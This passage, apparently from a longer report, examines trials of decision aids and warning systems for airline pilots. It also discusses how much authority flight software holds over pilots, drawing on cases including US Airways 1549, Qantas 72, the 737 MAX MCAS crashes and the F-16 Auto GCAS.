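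The two pilots in the recommendation group who avoided Hanover had both set the recommendations aside, looked for airports themselves and considered the traffic. Two pilots are a very small sample, but their behaviour fits the researchers' explanation that people think beyond a system's limits more easily when they start from the situation rather than the system's answer.

The problem persisted without a recommendation, as half the pilots with continuous support also went to Hanover. The system had marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots who had only the table saw the same runway report but dismissed it or didn't mention it. Many of those who saw it in red also thought it unimportant but found it hard to ignore. A coloured warning can therefore influence a decision much as a recommendation does, and its designers may not realise that they are giving advice.

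The second scenario was meant to test how pilots treat a suggestion they dislike. A passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommends Casablanca. Four other pilots consulted beforehand had said they would rather fly to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, which was about ten minutes closer, including seven of the eight who had only the table. The AI had no visible effect on the choice, so the scenario did not test this. It does show how far pilots' opinions in a discussion can differ from their decisions under time pressure, which is a good reason not to judge an assistant by interviews alone.

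### When the advice arrives

Many airlines train pilots to make decisions with FORDEC, which some write as FOR-DEC to mark a pause for reflection before the decision. A system that recommends an airport as soon as an emergency begins gives the pilot an answer before the first step of FORDEC. In the medical emergency, pilots who had only recommendations tended to start with the first airport on the list and look for reasons to reject it.

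Some pilots with continuous support had already made a plan in cruise, such as "if something urgent happens here, Casablanca". When the emergency came, those who also received a recommendation could use it to confirm their own choice. The group with both kinds of help decided 82 seconds faster on average than the group with recommendations alone. Zhang and colleagues call this difference significant, but they accepted a 10% risk of a false positive, where most researchers accept 5%. They also started timing only when the pilot switched to emergency mode, which left out any earlier planning. Planning early is still sensible, because pilots usually have more time to spare in cruise than in an emergency.

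The benefit was easily lost. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine before choosing an airport, and by then the aircraft had moved and their plans were out of date. Before Hamburg closed, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

One pilot compared the problem to crew resource management. If a captain begins by naming a favourite airport, the first officer will probably agree, so a good captain holds back. "Let the other one say it so that there is redundancy," the pilot said. Several pilots suggested that the system should likewise show its recommendation only after they had decided. Others wanted to enter their own criteria first. Earlier experiments with other kinds of decision, mostly involving non-experts, found that making people decide first reduces over-reliance, though they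 tend to dislike it. It also leaves them without help while they are deciding, a problem that continuous support is meant to solve.

A prototype called the Cognitive Shadow learns how a particular pilot makes decisions and alerts the pilot only when a choice differs from its prediction. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which three experienced pilots decided whether to continue or abandon unstable approaches, based on 15 variables. Models of the individual pilots predicted about 89% of their choices, and a model of the group predicted all of them.

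These figures measure how closely the system imitates pilots, not whether the pilots were right. A model trained on a pilot who habitually continues bad approaches would have no basis for flagging the next one. It could catch a slip that is unusual for that pilot, but it cannot provide an independent check on the pilot's bad habits. The group model might do better, unless the whole group shares the habit.

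Zhang and colleagues tested pilots one at a time, partly because it is hard to get two of them to the simulator on the same day, so none of this shows what would happen with a second pilot in the cockpit. A second pilot might have asked about the traffic at Hanover, but the same recommendation could also mislead both pilots, as in the example of the misheard runway.

### What explanations are good for

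In the NASA simulation, explanations raised trust, and many later designers have treated trust as the goal. But according to Zhang and colleagues' review of experiments outside aviation, explanations often lead people, including experts, to trust advice blindly. Telling people the system's confidence level has worked better, provided that the level is accurate.

In the diversion trial, the system partly explained its recommendations. Yellow and red markings showed where an airport barely met or failed a criterion, and the pilots could read and change the criteria. Six of the eight pilots in the recommendation group still overlooked the traffic. They could see how Hanover scored on each criterion, but traffic was not one of the criteria, so nothing on the screen pointed to it.

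The pilots' questions suggest that explanations would be more useful if they stated what the system had taken into account. Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly that, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Four asked how the system weighted the criteria, and only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. A pilot can check what the system included against what he or she knows about the flight. A note beside the recommendation saying that the system ignored traffic would have been more useful than a fuller account of the scoring formula.

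Explanations and recommendations also take up pilots' time. Two pilots warned that they would feel obliged to double-check a recommendation, and the timings give some support for this. In the engine failure, pilots with recommendations were on average 14 seconds slower than those with continuous support, even though the system had already done the ranking for them, but the difference is small enough to be chance. Pilots had a similar complaint about HARVIS, a European assistant that uses machine learning to propose new routes. Causse and colleagues report that it sometimes displayed so much data that it added to the pilots' workload.

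Some pilots in the diversion trial found that they could question the system better by changing the criteria and seeing whether the ranking changed. Most of them got their favourite airport to the top and took this as confirmation, but it was weak confirmation because they had adjusted the criteria until they got the answer they wanted. One pilot could not get his favourite to the top with any criteria he tried, and this made him reconsider.

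When the researchers asked what the system was good for, 30 of the 32 pilots praised the quick overview of information that they now have to collect from many places. Even the version without AI provided this. 17 pilots found the recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Nobody timed the pilots with the tools they use today, so the trial can't show how much they would gain from the overview alone, though it may well be more than they would gain from the AI.

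### Warnings on the approach

Other assistants monitor the aircraft or the pilot and warn when something seems wrong. Several deal with unstable approaches, in which an aircraft close to the runway is too fast, off the correct path or not yet set up for landing. Airlines require crews to abandon such an approach and go around, but crews often continue. A Flight Safety Foundation task force found that unstable approaches were a cause in 66% of 76 landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997.

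The EU-funded project SafeTeam built an assistant that predicts, about four nautical miles from the runway, whether the approach will be unstable. If it predicts that it will be, it displays the word "STABILIZE" in yellow on the pilot's main screen. The assistant uses a machine-learning model trained on recorded flights of the Airbus A320 family. In test data, the model's predictions of an unstable approach were right 85% of the time, but it detected only 53% of the unstable approaches.

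It did much worse in the trial described in SafeTeam's *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (2025). Five pilots from three airlines flew 24 approaches in a simulator in Munich, some with the assistant and some without, while the model assessed all of them. Eight approaches were unstable, seven of them because the aircraft was too fast. The model raised two alerts, one of which was false, so it missed seven of the eight. This may be partly because the simulator represented a Dornier 728, which is smaller and lighter than the A320, although the researchers had adjusted the speed signal to allow for the difference.

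The pilots went around once in the eight unstable approaches. SafeTeam claims in its summary that the results support a safety benefit, especially in getting pilots to go around when they should. That is hard to accept because, according to the experimental plan, the trial was too small to test this directly. Pilots mostly liked how the warning was displayed, but they could like it just as much if the model behind it were useless. An assistant that misses most unstable approaches may even do harm if pilots come to treat the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error with a far more reliable aid.

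HARVIS has a similar function that suggests a go-around when speed, flight path or configuration strays beyond limits based on expert pilots' knowledge. Seven professional pilots flew approaches with and without it in an A320 simulator. According to the review by Causse and colleagues, it significantly improved the accuracy and timing of their decisions to go around. This is the most encouraging performance result from any of these warning systems. Pilots reported high trust, particularly when HARVIS gave its reasons, but no significant drop in workload. Some of the people who wrote the review also worked on HARVIS, and the review does not give the size of the improvement.

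The Flight Eye Tracking Assistant (FETA) compares where a pilot is looking with the habits of 16 experienced airline pilots and calls out, for example, "check speed" if the pilot has neglected the airspeed for too long. In a simulator trial with five pilots, the callouts drew their eyes to the right instruments but did not always improve their flying. Workload and speed errors rose slightly in the easier scenarios, while the pilots tended to hold their heading better in the harder ones. Callouts distract a pilot who already has things under control, and they may also overlap with the controller's radio calls. Schwerd and Schulte later substantially reduced unnecessary alerts by having a similar system check whether the neglected reading mattered at that moment.

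### Helping a startled pilot

A sudden bang or flash can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds, when the pilot may also have to take over from the automation. HAIKU, another EU-funded project, developed an assistant called FOCUS for a pilot who faces this alone. A green light around the screens and in the cockpit brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle to help the pilot breathe slowly. A wristband vibrates 60 times a minute, like a calm heartbeat. An eye tracker follows the pilot's gaze, and the system draws a box around any important reading the pilot has not looked at for a while.

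In *FOCUS*, Duchevet, Vo and colleagues tested their assistant with five pilots in an A320 simulator. Lightning struck the aircraft on final approach and disabled some of the automation. Three of the pilots also flew a take-off in which cargo came loose and forced the nose up. FOCUS could not yet detect startle, so an experimenter switched on its support by hand. On average, the pilots rated their startle from the lightning at 7.0 out of 10.

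The pilots rated the boxes 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness. One pilot had missed a change in speed until a box drew attention to it. But the eye tracker sometimes failed to register that a pilot had looked at a reading, so the box stayed on the screen. Red boxes could then accumulate until pilots no longer knew where to look first. The pilots had no attention to spare for the breathing guide, and none of them noticed the wristband during the emergency. They were unsure whether the assistant had reduced the effects of startle.

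The pilots did not fly the same emergencies without FOCUS, so nobody can tell whether it helped them recover sooner. A review by Causse and colleagues, three of whom also worked on FOCUS, reports that pilots found it valuable but leaves out their doubts. No larger evaluation appears to have followed.

HAIKU has also developed a diversion assistant that weighs factors such as fuel, runway length and passengers' connections, and the crew can negotiate with it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) described it as still at a fairly early stage of design, with a prototype that licensed pilots could use in simulations.

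### Newer trials

Several larger trials have taken place since 2025, but the most informative ones have not yet reported measured results. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, describes a test of AIR-DA, which Collins Aerospace developed with Boeing. Twenty-one commercial pilots used the assistant in a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) from September 29 to October 30, 2025. It followed their radio exchanges with controllers during taxi and take-off, helped with decisions in cruise, and helped them prepare for landing. Each pilot flew every phase once with the assistant and once without it, while researchers recorded the pilot's eye movements and decisions. The researchers were still evaluating the data when CORDIS reported on the trial.

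The US Air Force Test Pilot School and Stanford University have compared the same pilots with and without an AI copilot in a real aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through a set of safety scenarios. The researchers wanted to measure workload, decision making and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures, which Casner's airline pilots struggled with. They reserved the most dangerous scenarios, such as one failure leading to another, for a simulator. Stanford plans to publish a paper, but researchers were still analysing the results when Aeronautics Magazine published *Air Force tests AI copilot to reduce pilot workload*. Test pilots train to investigate odd behaviour in aircraft, so they may be better than airline pilots at noticing when the assistant is wrong.

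In a simulator, DLR (2025) tested a display that lists pending tasks and shows whether the pilot or the assistant should do each one, a reminder that is needed when the division of duties shifts. It initially found that the display can support a pilot who is alone at the controls. DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), which tested two other aids in a simulator with 14 airline pilots, reports "great potential" for reducing workload. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* reports that another project, DARWIN, has taken a digital co-pilot on its first crewed test flights, which included simulated emergencies. Neither the reported potential nor the success of the flights is a measurement of how well the pilots performed.

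There is even less evidence on language-model assistants. The trial of *AdaptiveCoPilot* compared guidance adapted to the pilot's mental state with ordinary guidance and with guidance that varied at random. Causse and colleagues report that pilots finished tasks faster with the adapted guidance and that their mental load stayed in the desired range for more of the time. These results come from preparations on the ground, so they don't show how pilots would use such a system in an emergency. Yuan and colleagues tested language models on emergencies, but without pilots. They plan to release their simulated cockpit, which would let other researchers add a human crew.

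Some products have no published trial. Kairós Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC AI, named after the decision routine, is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. In 2026, EASA selected it as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in its first "AI Olympics", and attendees at the agency's AI conference in Cologne were to vote on the medals. Kairós says that the crew can trace the system's reasoning and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". AVweb reports this description but no trial results from the company or anyone independent, and a popular vote does not replace such results. The system's ability to identify uncertainty would be worth testing first. An evaluator could tell it that Hamburg is closed, provide no traffic data, and see whether it warns the crew that Hanover may be full.

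## How much authority do designers already hold over the aircraft?

Pilots can ignore an assistant's advice, but they cannot bank an Airbus A320 beyond 67 degrees while its flight computers are working normally, however hard they push the sidestick. Airbus engineers set that limit in the 1980s, making in advance a decision that the pilot of an older airliner would have made in flight, when they could see the mountain or aircraft they needed to avoid.

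They could do this because the A320 is a fly-by-wire aircraft. The sidestick sends an electrical signal to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. A control law is the set of rules that turns the pilot's input into a response, and engineers can write it so that the aircraft carries out only part of a command. Envelope protection, which doesn't require AI, works this way to keep the aircraft within limits of speed, angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air), bank or load.

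Designers had taken smaller decisions away from pilots long before this. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), a report for NASA, describes a device on some propeller aircraft after the Second World War. When it sensed that an engine had lost thrust, it turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag, without notifying the pilot first. This helped greatly when the engine had failed, but several accidents happened after the device shut down a working engine.

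### One full pull on the controls

Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation. Boeing's fly-by-wire 777 has soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by applying extra force to the controls. The A320's bank and pitch limits in the table match FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for users of a flight simulator. Load factor is lift divided by weight, so it is 1 g in level flight, and at 2 g the pilots feel twice their normal weight.

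| Quantity | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Stops at 67° | Beyond about 35°, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overpower it |
| Load factor | 2.5 g to −1 g with the flaps retracted, 2 g to 0 g with them extended | No software limit |
| Angle of attack | Stops short of the stall, at a maximum that depends on the flaps and other conditions | The pilot has to keep pulling to fly below a minimum speed, and the column shakes near the stall |
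| Pitch | 30° nose up, less at low speed or with full flaps; 15° nose down | No software limit |

Suppose a pilot descending at 320 knots sees a ridge ahead and pulls the controls all the way back. In the A320, the computers raise the nose until the aircraft reaches 2.5 g, the greatest load factor the software allows, and hold it there. As the aircraft climbs and slows, the angle of attack increases. Past a threshold, the sidestick controls angle of attack instead of load factor, and full deflection commands the maximum angle allowed. The pilot can hold the stick fully back, and the aircraft will climb without stalling. If the pilot lets go, the angle of attack returns to the threshold.

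In the 777, the control column gets harder to pull as the load increases, but nothing stops the pilot at 2.5 g. Certification rules require the structure to withstand that load without permanent damage, and 1.5 times as much, or 3.75 g, without breaking. A pilot who pulls between 2.5 and 3.75 g may bend the structure but clear the terrain. As the speed falls, the column starts to shake, and the pilot has to ease it forward slightly to stay on the edge of the stall. If the pilot keeps pulling, the aircraft will stall.

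If the pilot turns away from the ridge instead, the A320 rolls to 67 degrees and stops. Airbus had a reason for this figure. In a level turn, the load factor n depends on the bank angle φ:

n = 1 / cos φ

In a level turn at 67 degrees of bank, the load factor is about 2.5, so the aircraft could not hold its altitude in a steeper turn without exceeding the load limit. A 777 pilot can roll past 67 degrees by continuing to turn the wheel against the resistance.

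The A320's limits apply in full only under its "normal law". After certain failures, the aircraft changes to another control law with fewer protections, as the A330 did on Air France Flight 447. Pilots can also remove the limits by switching off some of the flight computers, but they would not have time to do that with a ridge just ahead.

### The case for each philosophy

Airbus designed its limits to help frightened pilots. According to the NTSB's report on US Airways Flight 1549, the A320's angle-of-attack protection is partly meant to let the pilot pull the stick fully back and get the best performance with little risk of a stall. Without it, the pilot has to find the best angle by feel and may pull too gently for fear of stalling. On this view, a hard limit lets pilots use more of the aircraft's performance, and losing the margin between 2.5 g and 3.75 g matters less because few pilots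 could use it accurately in an emergency.

Billings's principles of human-centred automation are the best-known argument on the other side. They start from the premise that pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, and so must be in command. To be in command, pilots have to be involved in the flight and informed about it. They must also be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to be predictable. The automation should also monitor the pilots, and each needs to know what the other intends.

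Hard limits conflict with the principle of command because, Billings writes, they put designers, rather than pilots, "in the position of ultimate command". Designers cannot foresee every emergency, and a pilot may very occasionally need to take an aircraft to its structural limits or beyond. Billings therefore advises designers to let pilots exceed normal limits unless there are "truly compelling reasons" not to. His model was the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, in which a pilot could override the limits by applying more force.

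Fighter designers had the same argument. The American F-16 had hard limits, while the Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 had soft limits, which the pilot could exceed as the handling gradually worsened. The chief test pilot of Mikoyan, which built the MiG-29, admitted that soft limits took more work to develop but thought they made better use of the pilot's intellect and initiative.

Billings supports his advice with past incidents. The pilots of one wide-body airliner had to bank abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, but this is weak evidence against Airbus's limits, since the A320 allows 67 degrees. Stronger evidence comes from several cases in which pilots exceeded the legal load limits. Nearly all of these aircraft recovered, though with damage. A hard limit would have prevented those manoeuvres.

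China Airlines Flight 006 is a well-known recovery of this kind. In 1985, the Boeing 747 lost power on one engine over the Pacific, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The crew pulled out at roughly 5 g, which damaged the tail, and landed in San Francisco. If the controls had limited them to 2.5 g, they might have hit the sea. But a bank limit might have prevented the roll that started the dive. A fair comparison would count both the emergencies that limits prevent and the recoveries they make impossible.

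### US Airways 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an A320, struck a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched the aircraft on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

The captain flew most of the descent at or slightly below the lowest speed recommended for normal flight. From 150 feet down to the water, the aircraft was so slow that its angle-of-attack protection was active. A spoken low-speed warning probably did not sound because the designers had given priority to the ground-proximity alerts, which went off 15 times in the last 300 feet.

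In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. According to the NTSB, the protection let him do this without risk of a stall. This was valuable because he had no engine power to recover with, and stress had narrowed his attention.

But other features of the protection software reduced his nose-up command. The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, below the maximum of 17.5 for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. The FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a summary of the accident, says that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose before touchdown.

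It is hard to say how much this mattered. The NTSB lists it among several things that can make a ditching harder, but found that the aircraft performed as well as it could in its condition at that moment. More speed earlier in the descent would have left more energy for the flare. In simulator tests, pilots who knew that both engines would fail met Airbus's ditching targets in only one of 12 attempts. The software was therefore at most one of several causes of the hard touchdown, which broke open the rear fuselage.

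The complaint about training is better founded, because Airbus's courses did not tell pilots that the protection could reduce their commands before the aircraft reached its maximum angle of attack. Sullenberger may have known the published limit, but he had no way of knowing that the software would stop him short of it. The NTSB recommended adding this to the training.

### Qantas 72

The flight envelope protection on US Airways 1549 had accurate data, but the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72 acted on false data. On October 7, 2008, the Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending short spikes of false readings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the command to spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

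The computers normally compared the angle of attack from all three units. If the values differed significantly, the computers kept using the last valid value for 1.2 seconds, FlightGlobal explains. This worked well for a single spike. But when another spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers stopped using the stored value, the false reading got through and the protection responded as if the aircraft were about to stall.

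The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. People who were not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

Airbus had not fully considered this kind of fault when it developed the software in the early 1990s. It has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from one unit cannot have this effect, according to the ATSB. Investigators never found out what set off the spikes, but Airbus could correct the algorithm without knowing the cause.

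The case shows that whether the software limits a command or gives one depends on the data. The protection limits how far the pilot can raise the nose when the data are correct, but here false data caused it to lower the nose when nobody had asked for it.

### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX move the main controls through cables and hydraulics, unlike pilots of the fly-by-wire 777. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The stabiliser's angle strongly affects whether the nose rises or falls.

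MCAS acted when the measured angle of attack was too high and the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. Each time, it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse this with electric switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. There was no limit on the total movement from repeated activations.

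The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air captain raised it again more than 20 times. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser's movement as a runaway, a fault they had trained for, and to respond within four seconds. This assumption followed accepted FAA standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. But a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault in a simulator in 2012, and had found it "catastrophic". CBS News reports that six internal documents recorded this result over several years. Boeing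 never told the FAA or the airlines, and the rules did not require it to.

In the real emergencies, the pilots also had to deal with several alarms that the false sensor reading set off at once, and the pilot manual did not mention MCAS, as Good Morning America reports. The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan at Boeing to downplay MCAS and the company's rejection of a light that would have shown pilots a problem with it. The committee accused Boeing of "concealing the very existence of MCAS from 737 MAX pilots", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

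By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines how to stop the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew used the two switches that cut off its electric motor, but then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and air loads on the tail made the wheel very hard to turn. They switched the motor back on to raise the nose, and MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

Before the FAA let the aircraft return to service, it required MCAS to use both sensors. The revised system also acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it by pulling on the column.

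### Limited, disclosed and overridable

Boeing was known for giving pilots final authority, yet it built a system that could overpower them. A manufacturer's design philosophy is therefore a poor guide to how much authority a particular piece of software has. More useful questions are how far the software can move the aircraft, what the pilots know about it, and how they can stop it.

MCAS did badly on all of these. Its authority was small only if it acted once, the first crew did not know it existed, and pilots had to find the right switches while they still had the strength to turn the wheel. The protection on US Airways 1549 did much better. It could reduce nose-up movement by a few degrees but could not drive the aircraft into the river, and pilots knew about it, though not about every feature. Qantas 72 falls in between, since the pilots knew the protection existed but could not override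 it quickly enough.

An override also has to be something pilots will do under stress. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped an automatic movement of the stabiliser in the opposite direction. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because a pilot's pull would have switched the system off just when it was meant to work, so the most natural reaction no longer stopped the stabiliser.

Regulators had seen a similar problem in 1994, when a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. The first officer had accidentally selected the automatic go-around, then pushed the column forward to continue the landing. In response, the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise the nose. The aviation journalist David Learmount explains that European certifiers had rejected "instinctive breakout", in which the autopilot disconnects if a pilot pushes hard enough. They wanted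 to prevent pilots from disturbing an automatic go-around in fog, so they required a deliberate disconnection. The FAA had approved instinctive breakout on aircraft whose certification it led.

Learmount writes that the crash would probably not have happened if the autopilot had disconnected when the first officer pushed. The European authorities dropped their requirement in March 1996 as a direct result of the crash. Their original reason was sensible, but the rule worked only if the pilot remembered that the autopilot was on and which mode it was in.

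These cases suggest that software pilots cannot easily override should meet stricter standards in other respects. Its effect should be small, pilots should know exactly what it does, and one bad sensor should not be enough to trigger it. These safeguards matter most for software that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. The cases do not prove that every limit needs an override. An A320 pilot who could exceed the angle-of-attack limit could also stall the aircraft by accident, which the limit is meant to prevent.

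### Responsibility without authority

Pilots complain that designers make decisions for which pilots are still held responsible. According to Billings, US regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority so that he or she can fulfill the ultimate responsibility for safety. A hard limit on the pilot's commands reduces that authority but not the responsibility. If people had died in the Hudson landing, investigators would have asked why the captain touched down so hard, even though software had reduced his last command.

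Boeing's assumption about MCAS was an extreme case of designers deciding what the crew would be responsible for. Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard against a sensor failure and gave them four seconds to act, but it didn't tell them about the system that would turn the failure into a dive.

A defender of hard limits can answer that pilots have always flown within limits chosen by somebody else. Designers decide the size of the wings and the thrust of the engines, and no captain feels less in command because of it. A 67-degree bank limit is similar if it is fixed and published and the pilot can plan around it. I find this argument convincing for the bank limit, but it does not excuse an unpublished software feature that reduces a pilot's pull on the controls by an amount the pilot could not have predicted.

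The more important reply is that limits prevent more accidents than they cause. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In Airbus's accident statistics, the generation of airliners with envelope protection has the lowest fatal accident rate, which may support having some kind of protection. The statistics cannot establish whether hard limits are better than soft ones, because that generation includes both the A320, which has hard limits, and the Boeing 777, which has soft ones.

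Earlier figures are even less specific. Billings cites a study by Lautmann and colleagues in which more automated airliners had substantially fewer accidents. He adds that the Boeing 757 and 767 had only one fatal accident between them in their first ten years. Neither aircraft has hard limits like Airbus's, so their record is not evidence for those limits.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (2011) reports that the ATSB knew of only one case in which the flaw behind Qantas 72 had pushed the nose down, in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Nobody died in that case, so if the protection prevented even one fatal stall in those hours, it probably saved more lives than the flaw took. However, the figure covers only this flaw and doesn't count emergencies in which a pilot needed more than the limit allowed.

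Hard limits might also make pilots less careful. Billings asks whether pilots will pay less attention to safe operating limits if they believe the software protects them. He mentions the A320 that crashed during a low, slow display flight at Habsheim, France, in 1988, after the crew flew below the values at which some protections stop working. One display flight is poor evidence about airline pilots. On Air France 447, the A330 stalled after losing its stall protection, which supports the case for the protection but also shows the danger of relying on it.

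Billings thought that such emergencies were too rare to settle the question. Today, airlines could gather better evidence from flight recorders, which can show when a protection became active and what the pilot was commanding. Analysts could then simulate each flight without the limit, or with a soft one, to see how many would have ended in a stall or a collision. They would still have to guess how the pilot would have behaved in a different aircraft, but they could at least count some of the accidents that the limit may have prevented.

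### Limits learned from data

So far, every limit has been a rule that somebody wrote. A trained model could set limits more flexibly. It might, for example, estimate the angle of attack from the aircraft's speed, weight and movement to check the sensors. A good estimate could have shown that the spikes on Qantas 72 were false, or that the sensor on Lion Air 610 was wrong. The model could also adjust a limit for ice on the wings or damage to the tail, where a fixed figure may be too generous.

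A learned bank limit would be harder to state to pilots than a fixed one. Airbus can print its 67-degree limit in a manual, and a test pilot can check it by holding the stick over. A learned limit may depend on dozens of measurements. Its designers could publish the training data, the conditions they tested and the errors they found. That would help a regulator, but a pilot near a ridge still wouldn't know how far the aircraft will turn.

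A trained model would also make it less clear who had made the decision. With a fixed limit, investigators can ask the engineers why they chose 2.5 g. Engineers who install a trained model are still responsible for it, but they may be unable to explain why it blocked a command.

An AI model would also be harder to repair. After Qantas 72, engineers found the 1.2-second weakness and rewrote the algorithm. Engineers can retrain a model on the readings it handled wrongly, but retraining may change its behaviour in situations where it used to work. They would need to repeat much of the testing, and a good result would apply only to the conditions tested.

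Billings anticipated part of this in 1991. He thought AI systems should start with non-critical functions and that AI systems that make decisions should probably not adapt, since adapting would make them less predictable. Freezing a model after training solves only part of the problem, because a small change in the input may still produce an unexpected output. EASA's initial restriction on machine learning would keep it out of the most critical flight-control software for now.

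Designers could reduce the risk by putting conventional software around the model. In an invented example, the model may request a lower nose, but fixed rules allow only one change of at most two degrees and cancel it if a pilot pulls back. These rules limit the model's authority and let pilots override it, even if nobody can fully predict its requests. Pilots can learn the rules, which restores some of the disclosure. However, the same limits apply when the model is right and a larger change is needed.

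This works less well for a model that only gives advice, because advice has no limit in degrees. Pilots formally have full authority to reject the advice, but they may follow it even when it is bad, as most of those who received only recommendations did in the Hanover scenario. The designers of a soft limit choose how much force the pilot needs to overcome it, and a test pilot can measure that force. The nearest equivalent for advice is how often crews follow it when it is wrong. The makers would have to measure that in a simulator before anyone could say how much authority the advice has.

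## When may a machine act without, or against, the pilot?

Envelope protection limits what a pilot's command can do, and MCAS moved a single surface on the tail. Other systems fly the whole aircraft in an emergency, for a few seconds or all the way to the runway, and some start without the pilot's approval. They are conventional automation, and at least one has clearly saved lives. Whether a machine should have this much authority depends mainly on how much time is left, how reliable its trigger is, how much harm a needless takeover would do, and whether a pilot can cancel it.

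### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Warnings had not solved the problem. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that warning systems tend to give false alarms and that an unconscious or disoriented pilot cannot respond to a real one.

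The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, acts without waiting for the pilot to respond. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. As the danger grows, two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off in advance.

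The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked three principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots who find the system a nuisance will switch it off, and then it can't prevent a crash. To learn what pilots would tolerate, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own comfort limit. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment when a full pull-up would still clear the ground. Suppose pilots pull up two seconds before it is too late. If the system waits until less than two seconds remain, a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will almost always have acted already, so the delay makes the trigger more reliable as well as less annoying.

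Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also liked that its manoeuvre matched their training. But the researchers warn that pilots could use the arrowheads to judge how low they can go, and so take more risks.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In one case, a student blacked out during a training flight, and the system had already begun recovering the aircraft when he came round and pulled harder. Both counts leave out needless pull-ups, so they do not show how often the system interferes. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that the developers kept adjusting the system's predictions and altitude margins to reduce nuisance activations.

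Because pilots insisted on final authority, an early test team let them override the system at any time. A document from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, one of Lyons's co-authors at NASA, on the result. When a pilot overrode the pull-up for only 0.3 seconds, the aircraft lost hundreds more feet of altitude. The team concluded that a total override would reduce the protection. A disoriented pilot may push the wrong way, and at that height there is no time to notice the mistake.

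### Opposite orders over Überlingen

The collision-avoidance system on airliners, TCAS, uses signals from nearby aircraft. It first warns the pilots of traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

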